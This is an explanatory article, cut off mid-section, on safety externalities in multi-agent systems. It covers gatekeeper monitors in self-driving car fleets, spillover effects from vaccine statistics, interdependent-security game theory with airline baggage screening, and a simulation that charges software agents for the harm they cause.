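# Safety externalities in multi-agent systems: when protecting some agents makes the whole fleet safer

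## What it means for one agent's protection to help the others

When several agents share a system, such as a road, an airspace or a computer network, a precaution by one can change the risk to the others. For example, two cars may be side by side on a motorway when the traffic ahead begins to brake. If the car on the left slows in time, it doesn't have to swerve into the right-hand lane to avoid the queue. This makes the car on the right safer too, even though its owner took no precaution and may never learn of the danger.

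Economists call an effect of one party's decision on others an externality when it does not change what the decision-maker pays or receives. A *safety externality* is an externality in which one agent's precaution changes other agents' risk. It is positive for the car on the right. It can also be negative. If the left-hand car brakes so sharply that the car behind runs into it, the precaution has moved some of the danger to the car behind.

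*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation of self-driving cars to claim that "gatekeepers" bring significant positive externalities even when few cars have them. A *gatekeeper* is a monitor that estimates the risk of an agent's planned behaviour and overrides or changes that behaviour when the risk passes a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of agents in the system that have the protection; traffic engineers also call this the penetration or adoption rate.

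In AI safety the idea goes back to *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It proposed a gatekeeper that would use mathematical proof to keep another AI system within agreed limits. In version 2.0 (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international consensus on this gatekeeper workflow less likely than before and turned the programme towards verification tools, to be applied first in cybersecurity. The gatekeepers in the traffic simulation are far more modest and don't use proofs. They forecast the next few moments and switch the car to a more defensive style of driving.

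### Four effects of one precaution

Vaccine researchers had to measure such benefits long before traffic engineers did. A vaccine protects the person who receives it and, by slowing the spread of infection, some people who do not. The usual methods for judging a treatment cannot account for this second effect because they assume that one person's outcome does not depend on who else received the treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) worked out what "the effect of a treatment" can mean under interference.

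Interference is common in traffic, where a car's risk depends partly on what the cars around it do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that drives a million miles without help from its test driver. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, but that estimate may fail if human drivers get used to automated cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

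In an invented example that separates the effects, twelve cars share a circuit. Without gatekeepers, each car has 10 crashes per million kilometres, counting a collision once for every car in it. Four cars then receive gatekeepers, so coverage is one third. The protected cars now have 4 crashes per million kilometres and the unprotected cars have 8.

| Effect | What it compares | Crashes per million km | As a share of the higher rate |
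|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Unprotected and protected cars in the same partly covered fleet | 8 − 4 = 4 | 50% |
| Spillover | Cars in a fleet with no protection and unprotected cars in the partly covered fleet | 10 − 8 = 2 | 20% |
| Total | Cars in a fleet with no protection and protected cars in the partly covered fleet | 10 − 4 = 6 | 60% |
| Overall | The average car in each of the two fleets | 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 | 33% |

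The 6.7 in the last row is the average over all twelve cars, (4 × 4 + 8 × 8) / 12. Vaccine researchers call spillover an "indirect effect" and usually report these effects as percentages, as in the last column. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) explains the same comparisons with two populations, one partly vaccinated and one unvaccinated.

Two identities relate these effects. Here R₁ is the crash rate of protected cars, R₀ is the rate of unprotected cars in the same fleet, B is the baseline rate with no protection anywhere, and c is coverage. The total effect, B − R₁, is the sum of the spillover, B − R₀, and the direct effect, R₀ − R₁, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. The fleet average is cR₁ + (1 − c)R₀, or R₀ − c(R₀ − R₁). The overall effect is B minus this average, which equals the spillover plus coverage times the direct effect, or 2 + ⅓ × 4 ≈ 3.3.

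Each of these rates is itself an average. Each of the twelve cars may or may not have a gatekeeper, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of protection, and a car could have a different crash rate under each one. With exactly four gatekeepers, there are 495 patterns, and any particular car is unprotected in 330 of them and protected in 165. Hudgens and Halloran average each car's outcomes over all the patterns that the allocation rule permits, and then average over the cars. The 8 in the example is therefore the rate for an unprotected car when the four others with gatekeepers are chosen at random. An operator who placed the four gatekeepers where they helped most might get a lower rate.

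The definitions used for vaccines also apply to traffic, but the size of the spillover from vaccines is no guide to the size of the spillover from gatekeepers. Halloran sets out a relation due to Ronald Ross, who wrote about "dependent happenings" in 1916: a person's rate of infection is the number of contacts per unit of time, times the chance of transmission at each contact, times the share of contacts who are infectious. Vaccinating other people lowers the last factor, which lowers the risk for unvaccinated people too. On a road, the share of nearby cars that are driving dangerously plays a similar part. But an infection can cause more infections, so one vaccination can prevent a whole chain of later cases, while most crashes cause no further crashes.

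### Why a safer average does not prove a spillover

If the gatekeepers in the example prevented every crash by their own cars but did nothing for the others, the four protected cars would have no crashes, the eight unprotected cars would still have 10 per million kilometres, and the fleet average would be 80 / 12, or 6.7. The fleet average and the overall effect of 3.3 would be the same as in the original example, but the spillover would be zero. Someone who saw only the two fleet averages could not tell the cases apart.

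The average crash rate can fall even while the unprotected cars become less safe. If the rate fell to 1 crash per million kilometres for the protected third of the cars and rose to 11 for the other two thirds, the fleet average would be 7.7, well below the baseline of 10.

The average alone can show that unprotected cars benefited only if it falls by more than the protected cars' share of crashes. Protected cars cannot have fewer than zero crashes, so they cannot account for a larger fall. If a third of the cars were chosen at random to receive gatekeepers, that limit is one third, and if the average fell by half, unprotected cars must have had fewer crashes too. A fall no larger than the coverage does not show whether unprotected cars benefited, and in the example the two are equal.

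The direct effect alone can also mislead, because it compares protected and unprotected cars in the same traffic, and both may have gained. Halloran describes a reanalysis of a 1980s cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, in which researchers grouped 6,415 clusters of related households into 700 neighbourhoods, with coverage mostly between 20% and 80%. The estimated direct effect generally shrank as coverage rose and was no longer statistically significant at the higher coverage, while the indirect and overall effects grew with the difference in coverage between the neighbourhoods compared. The more plausible explanation is that the vaccine had made unvaccinated women in well-covered neighbourhoods safer too, so someone comparing them with their vaccinated neighbours might have wrongly concluded that it did little.

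The direct effect also doesn't measure the device alone, because protected agents benefit from one another's protection. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, a study of computers exposed to malicious software, Lelarge (2012) calls this benefit a private externality and the effect on unprotected agents a public externality. If a lone car with a gatekeeper would have had 5 crashes per million kilometres, then the drop from 5 to 4 in the example is due to the other three gatekeepers. The spillover effect as defined here excludes the gain to protected cars because it counts only unprotected ones.

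### A design that measures the spillover

To measure all four effects, an experimenter needs several separate groups and two stages of random assignment. For example, an experiment might use forty closed circuits with twelve cars on each. The first stage randomly assigns twenty circuits to have no gatekeepers and twenty to have four each. The second stage randomly picks which four cars get them on each circuit with gatekeepers. The experimenter then records the crash rates of cars on the circuits with no gatekeepers, unprotected cars on the other circuits, and protected cars. In the worked example these rates were 10, 8 and 4, and every number in the table follows from them. Hudgens and Halloran showed that data from this two-stage randomisation identify the direct, indirect, total and overall effects.

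Each lottery prevents a different error. Without the first, gatekeepers might be installed on circuits that were already safer, so the difference between 10 and 8 would reflect both the spillover and the condition of the road. The second is needed because careful owners might be more likely to install gatekeepers, in which case the difference between 8 and 4 would reflect both the device and the driver. An experimenter who uses more than two levels of coverage can also see whether the spillover grows steadily or in jumps.

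The design depends on interference staying within each group, an assumption statisticians call *partial interference*. Closed circuits satisfy it, but neighbouring towns do not if people drive between them. Many analyses add a second assumption, *stratified interference*, that an agent's outcome depends only on its own protection and the proportion of its group that is protected, regardless of which members those are. This is doubtful for cars, because a gatekeeper in the car directly ahead probably matters more than one in a car half a kilometre behind.

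Two-stage randomised experiments are rare. Halloran knows of no vaccine trial with this design, and *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes such trials as "rarely conducted or justified". *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a two-stage experiment in Honduras, in which researchers randomly assigned villages to different doses of a household health programme and then randomly selected households within each village.

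A simpler design uses only the first lottery. In a trial in Senegal that Halloran reviews, twenty villages received either an influenza vaccine or a polio vaccine for their children, and researchers monitored all residents for influenza, vaccinated or not. In the first year, the total effect on vaccinated children was a 43.6% reduction in illness from the seasonal strain (95% confidence interval 18.6% to 60.9%). The estimated indirect effect was 15.4% (−22.0% to 41.3%). The vaccine helped the children who received it, but the data were compatible with a sizeable benefit to their neighbours, no benefit, or harm. In the second year, when the vaccine matched the circulating strains, the indirect effect against one of them was 56.4% (39.0% to 68.9%).

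So a single season's trial can miss a large spillover, partly because the effective sample size is the number of groups. Forty circuits with twelve cars each provide forty independent observations of coverage, not 480, and a trial big enough to establish the total effect may be much too small to detect the spillover.

Simulation removes most of these obstacles. Cars in one run cannot collide with cars in another, so partial interference holds by construction, and a thousand more runs take only computing time. *Spillover benefit of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* reports a two-stage randomised trial inside an agent-based model, which simulates each individual and their contacts. Anyone with a traffic simulator could test gatekeepers the same way, by comparing runs without gatekeepers to runs where a random few cars have them, and counting crashes separately for protected and unprotected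 cars. How far the results applied to real roads would depend on how well the simulated drivers resembled real ones.

### One owner or many

The spillover effect is a change in crashes, and it is an externality only if some of the losses fall on someone other than whoever decides which cars to protect. If one company makes that decision, owns all twelve cars and pays for every crash, each unprotected car still avoids two crashes per million kilometres, but the spillover is not an externality because the company itself saves the money.

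Suppose each of the twelve cars drives a million kilometres, a crash costs the owner of each car involved $1,000, and a gatekeeper costs $8,000 over that distance. Four gatekeepers prevent 6 crashes for each of the four protected cars and 2 for each of the eight others, or 40 in all. Someone who owned all twelve cars would buy the four gatekeepers, because they cost $32,000 and save $40,000. If each car has its own owner, nobody buys one, because it would cost the buyer $8,000 and save that buyer at most $6,000, even though four gatekeepers would leave the twelve owners $8,000 better off in total.

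Lelarge finds the same gap in computer networks. An agent that protects its own machine lowers the risk to the whole network but gets only part of the benefit, so agents who decide separately invest less in protection than would be best for the group. Game theory can describe how their incentives change as others adopt protection.

Many real systems fall between the two cases. A robotaxi company may own hundreds of cars and share the road with thousands owned by others. In the example, a company that owned the four protected cars and two of the others would count 28 of the 40 avoided crashes as its own. The gatekeepers would save it $28,000 but cost $32,000, so it would not buy them.

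Where the spillover is negative, separate owners make the opposite mistake and buy protection that costs more than it saves across the fleet. Suppose crashes per million kilometres fall to 1 for protected cars and rise to 11 for unprotected ones. Each buyer pays $8,000 for a gatekeeper and saves $9,000 by avoiding 9 crashes. A single owner of all twelve cars would not buy the four gatekeepers, because they would prevent 36 crashes but add 8, saving $28,000 at a cost of $32,000.

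## Game theory: who pays for protection and who benefits

In the circuit example, each owner turned down a gatekeeper because it cost more than it would have saved them. The saving can depend on how many other owners already have one. If protection becomes more valuable as others adopt it, a few early buyers may lead everyone else to buy it. If it becomes less valuable, early buyers give the others a reason not to.

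*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) appeared a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and models decisions about whether to pay for protection. Its main example is airlines that exchange luggage, and it applies the same reasoning to computer networks and to fires in blocks of flats.

### Two airlines that exchange luggage

Each of two airlines decides whether to screen the bags its own passengers check in, at a cost of c. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb in one of those bags, and a probability q of passing on a bomb that destroys one of the other airline's planes. A bombing costs the victim L. Screening reduces both probabilities to zero, but it covers only bags checked in at the airline's own desks. A bag transferred from the other airline is loaded without screening.

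The model also assumes that an airline can suffer the loss only once, because a second disaster would add nothing to the first. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of Pan American Airways, whose collapse they trace to the 1988 bombing of Flight 103. The bomb was in a bag transferred from another airline.

The paper illustrates the model with p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95. The table shows one airline's expected combined cost from screening and losses.

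| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | 95 | 95 + 200 = 295 |
| **This airline does not screen** | 100 | 100 + 180 = 280 |

The 180 in the last cell is 0.9 × 200, because a bomb from the other airline matters only in the 90% of cases when the airline has not already lost a plane to one of its own bags.

If the other airline screens, an airline pays c to screen or expects to lose pL without screening, so it should screen if c is below pL, which is 100. If the other airline does not screen, the airline's expected cost is c + qL with screening and pL + (1 − p)qL without. It should then screen only if c is below pL(1 − q), which is 80. The limit is lower because, with probability q, a bomb from the other airline destroys the plane anyway and the money spent on screening is wasted.

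If screening costs less than 80, each airline does better by screening whatever the other does, so screening is a dominant strategy. Between 80 and 100 there are two Nash equilibria, situations in which neither airline gains by changing its own decision alone. Both airlines screen in one, and neither does in the other. Above 100, neither airline screens voluntarily. But each expects to lose 280 when neither screens, so both would be better off if both screened at any price below 280. Between 100 and 280 the airlines are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by not screening whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had screened.

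The price of 95 falls in the range with two equilibria. If neither airline screens and one of them starts, its expected cost rises from 280 to 295, while the other's falls from 280 to 100. Neither therefore wants to go first. But if both screened, each would pay only 95, and neither would want to stop.

This example also shows how comparing the two airlines can mislead someone trying to measure the benefit of screening. The spillover effect is 180, but the direct effect is minus 100, because the airline that screens expects to lose 200 to transferred bags while the airline that doesn't screen expects to lose only 100. An investigator who compared these losses might conclude that screening did harm, even though it cut the screening airline's own expected losses from 280 to 200.

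### How much depends on the numbers

The value of q in this example is very high. Kunreuther and Heal introduce q as the probability that an airline transfers a dangerous bag once it has accepted one, but their payoffs use it as the overall probability that an airline that doesn't screen transfers a bomb. If a bomb had to be accepted and then transferred, the probability would be p × q, or 2%, and the lower limit would rise from 80 to 98. At a price of 95, each airline would then screen regardless of what the other did.

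The range with two equilibria runs from pL(1 − q) to pL, so its width is q times the upper limit. If pL were 100 and the chance of harm from the other airline were one in a million, the range would run only from 99.9999 to 100.

The range with two equilibria also depends on the loss being one that can happen only once. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives this as one of three conditions behind the result, along with risk that depends on what others do and an element of chance. Most car crashes don't meet it, since a driver can have a second crash. If losses add up, a gatekeeper that prevents only its own car's mistakes saves its owner pL whatever the other owners do, and the range disappears. The owner still ignores the qL that the gatekeeper saves other people. So for ordinary collisions, the model gives a strong reason to expect too little protection, but only a weak reason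 to expect that a few early buyers will lead many others to buy.

### From two agents to many

With n airlines, Kunreuther and Heal assume that a transferred bag is equally likely to go to any of the other n − 1, so each unscreened airline sends a given partner a bomb with probability q/(n − 1). An airline that screens avoids a loss only if none of the others sends it one. If no other airline screens, its expected loss to transferred bags is

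X(n,0) = {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)}L

where the zero stands for the number of other airlines that screen. Screening alone is worthwhile if c is below p[L − X(n,0)].

For ten airlines and the same values of p, q and L, the formula gives X(10,0) ≈ 183 and a limit of about 81.7. The working paper prints X(10,0) as 18.4 in one place and 18.6 in another, but the decimal point seems to be misplaced, because its limits of 81.6 and 81.4 fit losses of 184 and 186.

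Going from two airlines to ten hardly changes the limit. More airlines might send a bomb, but each sends fewer bombs to any one partner because a bomb can destroy only one plane.

An intruder in a computer network can break into one machine and go on to damage all the others. A protected machine then escapes only if every one of the n − 1 unprotected machines fails to pass the intrusion on. The expected loss from others is [1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)]L, so the price below which protecting alone is worthwhile is pL(1 − q)^(n − 1). This falls quickly as the network grows:

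| Number of agents | Limit if harm reaches one other agent | Limit if harm can reach all others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 1.4 |

In both columns, an agent whose partners are all protected would pay up to 100 for protection. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that protecting is never a dominant strategy in the network case if it costs anything, but this is strictly true only as the number of agents grows without limit. In a network of ten, protecting a machine is still a dominant strategy at any price below 13.4.

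Even a small chance of an intrusion spreading between any two machines can matter in a large network. If each of a thousand machines has a 0.1% chance of passing an intrusion to any given other machine, the owner of the only protected machine gets about 37% of the benefit they would get if all the others were protected too. The range of protection costs with two equilibria is then wide, even though each machine poses little danger to any other. The model therefore fits software agents that share credentials or storage better than it fits cars.

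Many systems lie between these two cases because harm spreads only to neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal discuss sprinklers in a block of flats, where a serious fire usually damages only the same floor and those just above and below. If a fire can reach a flat from m others, the limit is pL(1 − q)^m, however tall the building is. Cars are similar, since a careless driver endangers only the vehicles nearby.

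### Tipping, and the agents who matter most

When there are two equilibria, enough early adopters can move everyone from one to the other. The economist Thomas Schelling popularised this idea, called *tipping*, in the 1970s with his work on neighbourhood segregation.

The number of airlines that must start screening before the rest will follow depends on the price of screening. In the ten-airline example with a price of 95, an airline gains by screening only if at least seven of the other nine screen, so seven must start before the remaining three will follow. At a price of 85, two are enough. Once all ten screen, screening saves each airline 100, which is more than either price, so whoever paid the first few to start can stop paying. At a price of 105, the payments would have to continue indefinitely, because each airline would stop screening as soon as the payments ended.

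When agents differ, one of them may be able to tip the rest into investing in protection. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines and a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in their own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to one of their two partners. Airline 3 has a 50% chance of passing one on. Airlines 1 and 2 would each pay 85 for screening.

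If nobody screens, airline 1 faces a 25% chance of a bomb from airline 3 and a 5% chance of one from airline 2. Screening is then worth 71.25 to airline 1, less than its price of 85. If only airline 2 screened, that value would rise to 75, still below the price. If only airline 3 screened, the value would rise to 95, and airlines 1 and 2 would both screen. The working paper gives 90 instead of 95 because it does not halve the risk from airline 2 in this step as it does in the others, but both figures are above the price.

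A *cascade* is a chain in which one airline's decision to screen leads another to screen, which in turn leads a third to do so. If airline 2's price for screening were 97, airline 3's decision to screen would at first lead only airline 1 to do the same. Once airlines 1 and 3 were both screening, screening would be worth 100 to airline 2, which is more than its price, so airline 2 would screen too.

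Heal and Kunreuther call a group that can tip all the others a *critical coalition*. It is minimal if no smaller group within it could do the same. In the three-airline example, airline 3 is a minimal critical coalition by itself. It may have no reason of its own to screen, but the others would benefit from paying it to do so. Airlines 1 and 2 each expect to lose about 359 when nobody screens and would pay only 85 if everybody did, so together they could give airline 3 up to about 547 and still be better off.

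*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) sets out when such coalitions exist. The main condition is "increasing differences", which means that each agent gains more from protecting itself as more of the others do so. Suppose each agent would lose by protecting itself alone but gain by doing so once all the others have. If agents adopt protection one after another, the gain to those still waiting must turn from negative to positive at some point, and the agents who adopted before then have tipped the rest.

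It is easy to find the smallest coalition that will lead the rest to adopt protection if each agent poses the same danger to all the others, regardless of who else has adopted. One ranks the agents by the harm they do to others and adds them to the coalition from the top until the rest want to follow. If the danger depends on who has adopted, the ranking must be redone after each choice. If agents also endanger some partners more than others, there may be no shortcut to checking every order of adoption, and the number of orders grows enormously with the number of agents. Heal and Kunreuther consider equal danger to all partners implausible for airlines but realistic for computer networks.

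*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that, in its model, the smallest critical coalition is also the cheapest, so a regulator doesn't need to look for a larger group of agents who are cheaper to persuade. To use this result, a regulator would have to know what protection costs each agent and how much danger each one creates.

### When other people's protection is a reason not to buy

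With vaccination, by contrast, protection becomes less valuable to each person as more people get it. If a disease spreads only between people, the vaccine is most valuable to someone when nobody else is vaccinated and has no value when everyone else is. Kunreuther and Heal point out that, as a result, even among identical people some will get vaccinated and others won't, whereas identical airlines in their model all make the same choice.

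The two cases differ because airline screening stops only harm that starts with the buyer, while a fully effective vaccine also stops harm that arrives from others. A scanner that also checked transferred bags would remove all of the buyer's risk. The first of the two airlines to install one would save 280. It would also stop sending bombs to its partner, whose remaining risk would be 100, so a second scanner would save the partner only 100.

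At a price of 150, one airline would buy a scanner and the other would free ride, though each would prefer that the other buy it. With only two airlines, this is a good outcome because a second scanner would cost more than it saved. At a price of 300, neither would buy one, even though a single scanner would save the buyer 280 and the other airline 180, for a total of 460.

Lelarge calls protection "strong" if it stops others from harming the agent who has it, and "weak" if it only reduces that harm. Strong protection leads to free riding. With weak protection, the same network can show free riding at some levels of coverage and the opposite at others, where agents have more reason to protect themselves as more of the others do. In one of Lelarge's examples, each computer has ten neighbours on average and a 1% chance of direct infection if unprotected. An infected computer has a 50% chance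 of infecting an unprotected neighbour and a 10% chance of infecting a protected one.

By Lelarge's formula, protection lowers the owner's chance of infection by about 36 percentage points when nobody else has it. The reduction grows to about 53 points when 90% of machines have protection, then shrinks to 1 point when all the others have it. At low coverage, a protected machine has so many infected neighbours that it is still likely to catch the infection from one of them. Protection helps more as the number of infected neighbours falls, until almost every machine is protected and there is hardly any infection left to avoid.

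A gatekeeper in a car is probably weak protection in this sense. It stops some of its own car's mistakes and may brake in time to avoid some crashes caused by other drivers, but it cannot stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. If it mainly protects the car from other drivers' mistakes, wider adoption will make it less valuable to the next buyer. Lelarge's finding that separate owners invest too little holds for both strong and weak protection, so a rising incentive to adopt makes tipping possible but does not ensure that enough agents will adopt.

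### Ownership, insurance and liability

If screening cost 95 per airline, a company that owned both airlines would pay 190 to screen at both rather than face an expected loss of 560. It would keep screening at both at any price up to 280 per airline, whereas separate owners might stop at 80 and would certainly stop at 100.

Common ownership doesn't help if the parts of the company still decide separately. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther treat the divisions of a firm like machines on a network, because a large enough loss in one can bring down the rest. They point to Barings, the British merchant bank destroyed by the positions of one trader in its Singapore branch. A manager who controls risk carefully can still lose everything if another division does not, so managers have less reason to be careful. A fleet operator could face the same problem if each depot decided whether to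 pay for gatekeepers out of its own budget.

Dividing a system among more owners does not always make things worse. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) examined networks in which each defender protects several targets. When the targets were strongly interdependent, splitting the network among a moderate number of defenders led to significant underinvestment, but splitting it among many could give nearly optimal results. When the targets were only weakly interdependent, having more defenders tended to cause overinvestment. This can happen when protecting one target puts others at greater risk, as a visible burglar alarm may.

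An insurer could reward protection with a lower premium, but an ordinary insurer pays only for its own customer's losses, regardless of who caused them. Its discount for the first airline to screen would therefore be at most 80, less than the 95 that screening costs. An insurer that covered both airlines would save 260 when the first began to screen, so it could offer a discount large enough to cover the cost. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) reviews work by Hofmann in which a monopoly insurer does better than a competitive market and may reach the best outcome for society by charging customers different premiums.

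Such an insurer would need to know whether its customers take the precautions they promise. La notes that in a model by Lelarge and Bolot, insurance encouraged protection only when there was no *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. One failure can also harm many customers at once. Ogut and colleagues, whom La also reviews, suggest that such losses could cause the cyberinsurance market to fail.

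Liability addresses the same gap by making the airline that sent the bomb pay for the plane it destroyed. If courts could always identify the source, an unscreened airline would face at least 280 in expected losses and compensation, so it would screen at any price below 280, as a single owner would. But Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which an agent had been held liable for harming another by not investing in protection, and after an explosion it may be impossible to tell which airline accepted the bag. They also cite an American ruling under which a person who negligently starts a fire is liable to the owner of the first building but not to the owners of buildings the fire spreads to. Identifying the source should be easier when cars or software agents keep detailed logs, although a crash caused by several vehicles may still have no single source.

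### Taxes, mandates and refusing unprotected partners

A tax on airlines that don't screen needs to cover only the loss an airline takes by screening first. That loss is 15 in the two-airline example and about 13 with ten airlines (c − p[L − X(10,0)] = 95 − 81.7). If every airline responds by screening, none pays the tax. A subsidy of about 13 to each airline that screens would have the same effect on their decisions, but paying all ten would cost the government about 130.

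This tax of 13 is far smaller than the harm it prevents. An unscreened airline costs the other nine between about 150 and 200 in expected losses, depending on how many of them screen. The small tax is enough because it only has to move the airlines to an outcome they already prefer, but it works only if the government knows the price of screening. At a price of 99, airlines would pay the tax rather than screen, because the first to screen would be about 17 worse off.

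The government can set a charge equal to the full harm without knowing that price. Each airline then weighs its own screening cost against the whole benefit and makes the right decision on its own. La proves a general version for large networks. Under a mild technical condition, selfish agents who pay for the harm they do to others have a single equilibrium, which has the lowest total cost. But the government must measure the harm, which La regards as one of the main difficulties.

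Agents may also refuse to join a scheme that would help the group. La describes a mechanism by Naghizadeh and Liu that leads agents to the best collective outcome, but some would do better by staying out. Agents could instead all hand their security to one specialist company, which would take the spillovers into account. In work by Zhao and colleagues that La reviews, agents want to do this only when there are few of them.

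A mandate avoids the problem of voluntary membership. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress required airlines to screen all checked bags for bombs. Such a mandate removes the risk of going first and doesn't require anyone to calculate a tax, but it also applies to airlines for which screening costs more than it saves everyone in total. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a narrower rule that would require screening only of bags transferred to another airline. That would protect the airlines receiving those bags and let each airline decide how to handle the risk to its own planes.

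An association can also make protection a condition of doing business. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that do not. The refusal would stop bombs from arriving in transferred bags, so a member's own screening would be worth 100 instead of 80, enough to justify a price of 95. An airline outside the association would also lose connecting passengers. Kunreuther and Heal note that IATA members already honoured a non-member's tickets only if the tickets followed IATA's fare rules.

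*Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that most of the literature assumes agents decide without cooperating, although in practice they secure themselves jointly. How much it helps to refuse to deal with unprotected agents depends on whether agents can choose whom they deal with. For example, a software agent can decline messages from another that lacks a monitor, but a driver has no control over which cars will be in the next lane.

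### Charging simulated agents for the harm they cause

A charge can reduce harm only if the agents who pay it have a safer option. The airlines in the model have one because they can always screen. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested a charge on agents that had no safer option.

In the SWARM simulation, software agents propose interactions to one another and accept or reject them. The program estimates the probability that each interaction is harmful from signs such as task progress and the amount of rework. "Toxicity" is the average of this probability across accepted interactions. The researchers varied the share of the expected harm charged to each party from none to all, and ran each setting with five random seeds.

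| Share of expected harm charged to each party | Toxicity | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3150 | 262.1 |
| 10% | 0.3150 | 229.2 |
| 30% | 0.3150 | 163.2 |
| 50% | 0.3150 | 97.3 |
| 70% | 0.3150 | 31.4 |
| 100% | 0.3150 | −67.5 |

The charge did not reduce harm. Toxicity and its spread across the five seeds are the same to four decimal places in every row, while welfare falls linearly, by about 33 for every ten percentage points. Aiersilan and Savitt explain that their agents were scripted and could not adapt to the charge, so they behaved the same way each time and only the amount they were charged changed.

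The drop in welfare is also less alarming than it looks. Welfare here appears to be the sum of the agents' payoffs, so it leaves out harm until someone is charged for it. Under the payoff equations, both parties are charged for the same harm, so at a share of 100% the pair pays for it twice. At 50% they pay for it once, and welfare is still positive, at 97.3. Aiersilan and Savitt's conclusion that charging for the full harm makes the system unsustainable therefore depends on the double charge.

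In a companion experiment, agents could adjust how good an interaction had to be before they accepted it. At the full charge, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed standard. This shows the benefit of letting agents adapt when there is a charge, but not how much the charge itself contributed, because the reported results do not compare adaptive agents with and without it.

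Other financial penalties did little better with the scripted agents. Raising a tax on every transaction from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. The tax applied to good and bad transactions alike, so even agents able to respond would have had little reason to become safer. Raising the chance of a random audit from zero to 50% left toxicity almost unchanged, at about 0.30.

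Temporarily excluding the worst agents had more effect. A "circuit breaker" froze any agent whose recent toxicity passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8%, from 0.327 to 0.300, and reduced welfare by 26%. Exclusion can work on scripted agents because it changes who takes part, even if no agent changes its behaviour. But lowering the threshold further, to 0.20, raised toxicity to 0.335 and cut welfare to 38, so excluding more agents did not make the remaining interactions safer.

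## Models of how total risk falls as coverage grows

Game theory helps predict how many owners will buy protection, but not how much safer the fleet will be. A gatekeeper in every sixth vehicle may prevent nearly a third of all crashes if one protected vehicle is enough to make an encounter safe, but hardly any if it isn't.

### When two vehicles meet

Suppose 24 vehicles share a road, every pair is equally likely to meet, and every crash involves exactly two vehicles. There are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 possible pairs. If four vehicles have gatekeepers, the other 20 form 190 pairs with no protection. The remaining 86 pairs, or 31% of all pairs, contain at least one protected vehicle, and six of those, or 2% of all pairs, contain two.

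Protection is *one-sided* if it works when either vehicle in an encounter has it. A gatekeeper that can avoid a crash whatever the other driver does would be one-sided. Protection is *two-sided* if it works only when both have it, as with a radio warning between two equipped cars. The table shows the share of crashes that each kind prevents if it never fails.

| Protected vehicles | Coverage | Crashes prevented, one-sided | Crashes prevented, two-sided |
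|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 31% | 2% |
| 8 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| 12 | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 18 | 75% | 95% | 55% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a large fleet with coverage f, the chance that neither vehicle in an encounter has protection is (1 − f)². One-sided protection therefore prevents a share of crashes equal to 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f². Two-sided protection prevents a share equal to f², the chance that both vehicles have it. When f is small, f² is tiny, so one-sided protection prevents a share of crashes almost twice the share of vehicles that carry it.

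An unprotected vehicle benefits from one-sided protection in proportion to coverage. If four of the 24 vehicles have gatekeepers, an unprotected vehicle's risk falls by 17%, because four of the 23 others it might meet are protected. Two-sided protection does nothing for it, even if every other vehicle has a gatekeeper.

The first vehicle with one-sided protection makes 23 pairs safe. The second adds only 22, because its encounters with the first were already safe, and the last adds none. With two-sided protection, the first vehicle adds none, the second adds one and the last adds 23. One-sided protection therefore becomes less valuable to each new buyer, which encourages free riding, while two-sided protection becomes more valuable, which makes tipping possible. In both cases a prevented crash spares two vehicles, so half the benefit of each purchase goes to someone other than the buyer.

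A gatekeeper that stops only its own driver's mistakes is neither one-sided nor two-sided. If each crash results from one driver's mistake and all drivers are equally prone to mistakes, crashes fall in exact proportion to coverage, so gatekeepers in a sixth of the cars prevent a sixth of the crashes. An unprotected car's risk falls by only about a twelfth, because half of that risk comes from its own driver, whose mistakes the gatekeepers in other cars don't stop.

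One-sided protection can also lose its early advantage if it often fails. Suppose a gatekeeper prevents a share e of the crashes that would otherwise occur in its encounters, and two gatekeepers in the same encounter fail independently. If a share f of vehicles have gatekeepers, the fleet avoids 1 − (1 − ef)² of its crashes. When e is 50%, gatekeepers in a sixth of the vehicles prevent 16% of crashes, slightly less than a proportional share. At low coverage, the gain is more than proportional only if a gatekeeper prevents more than about half of the crashes in its encounters.

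### When harm spreads from one agent to another

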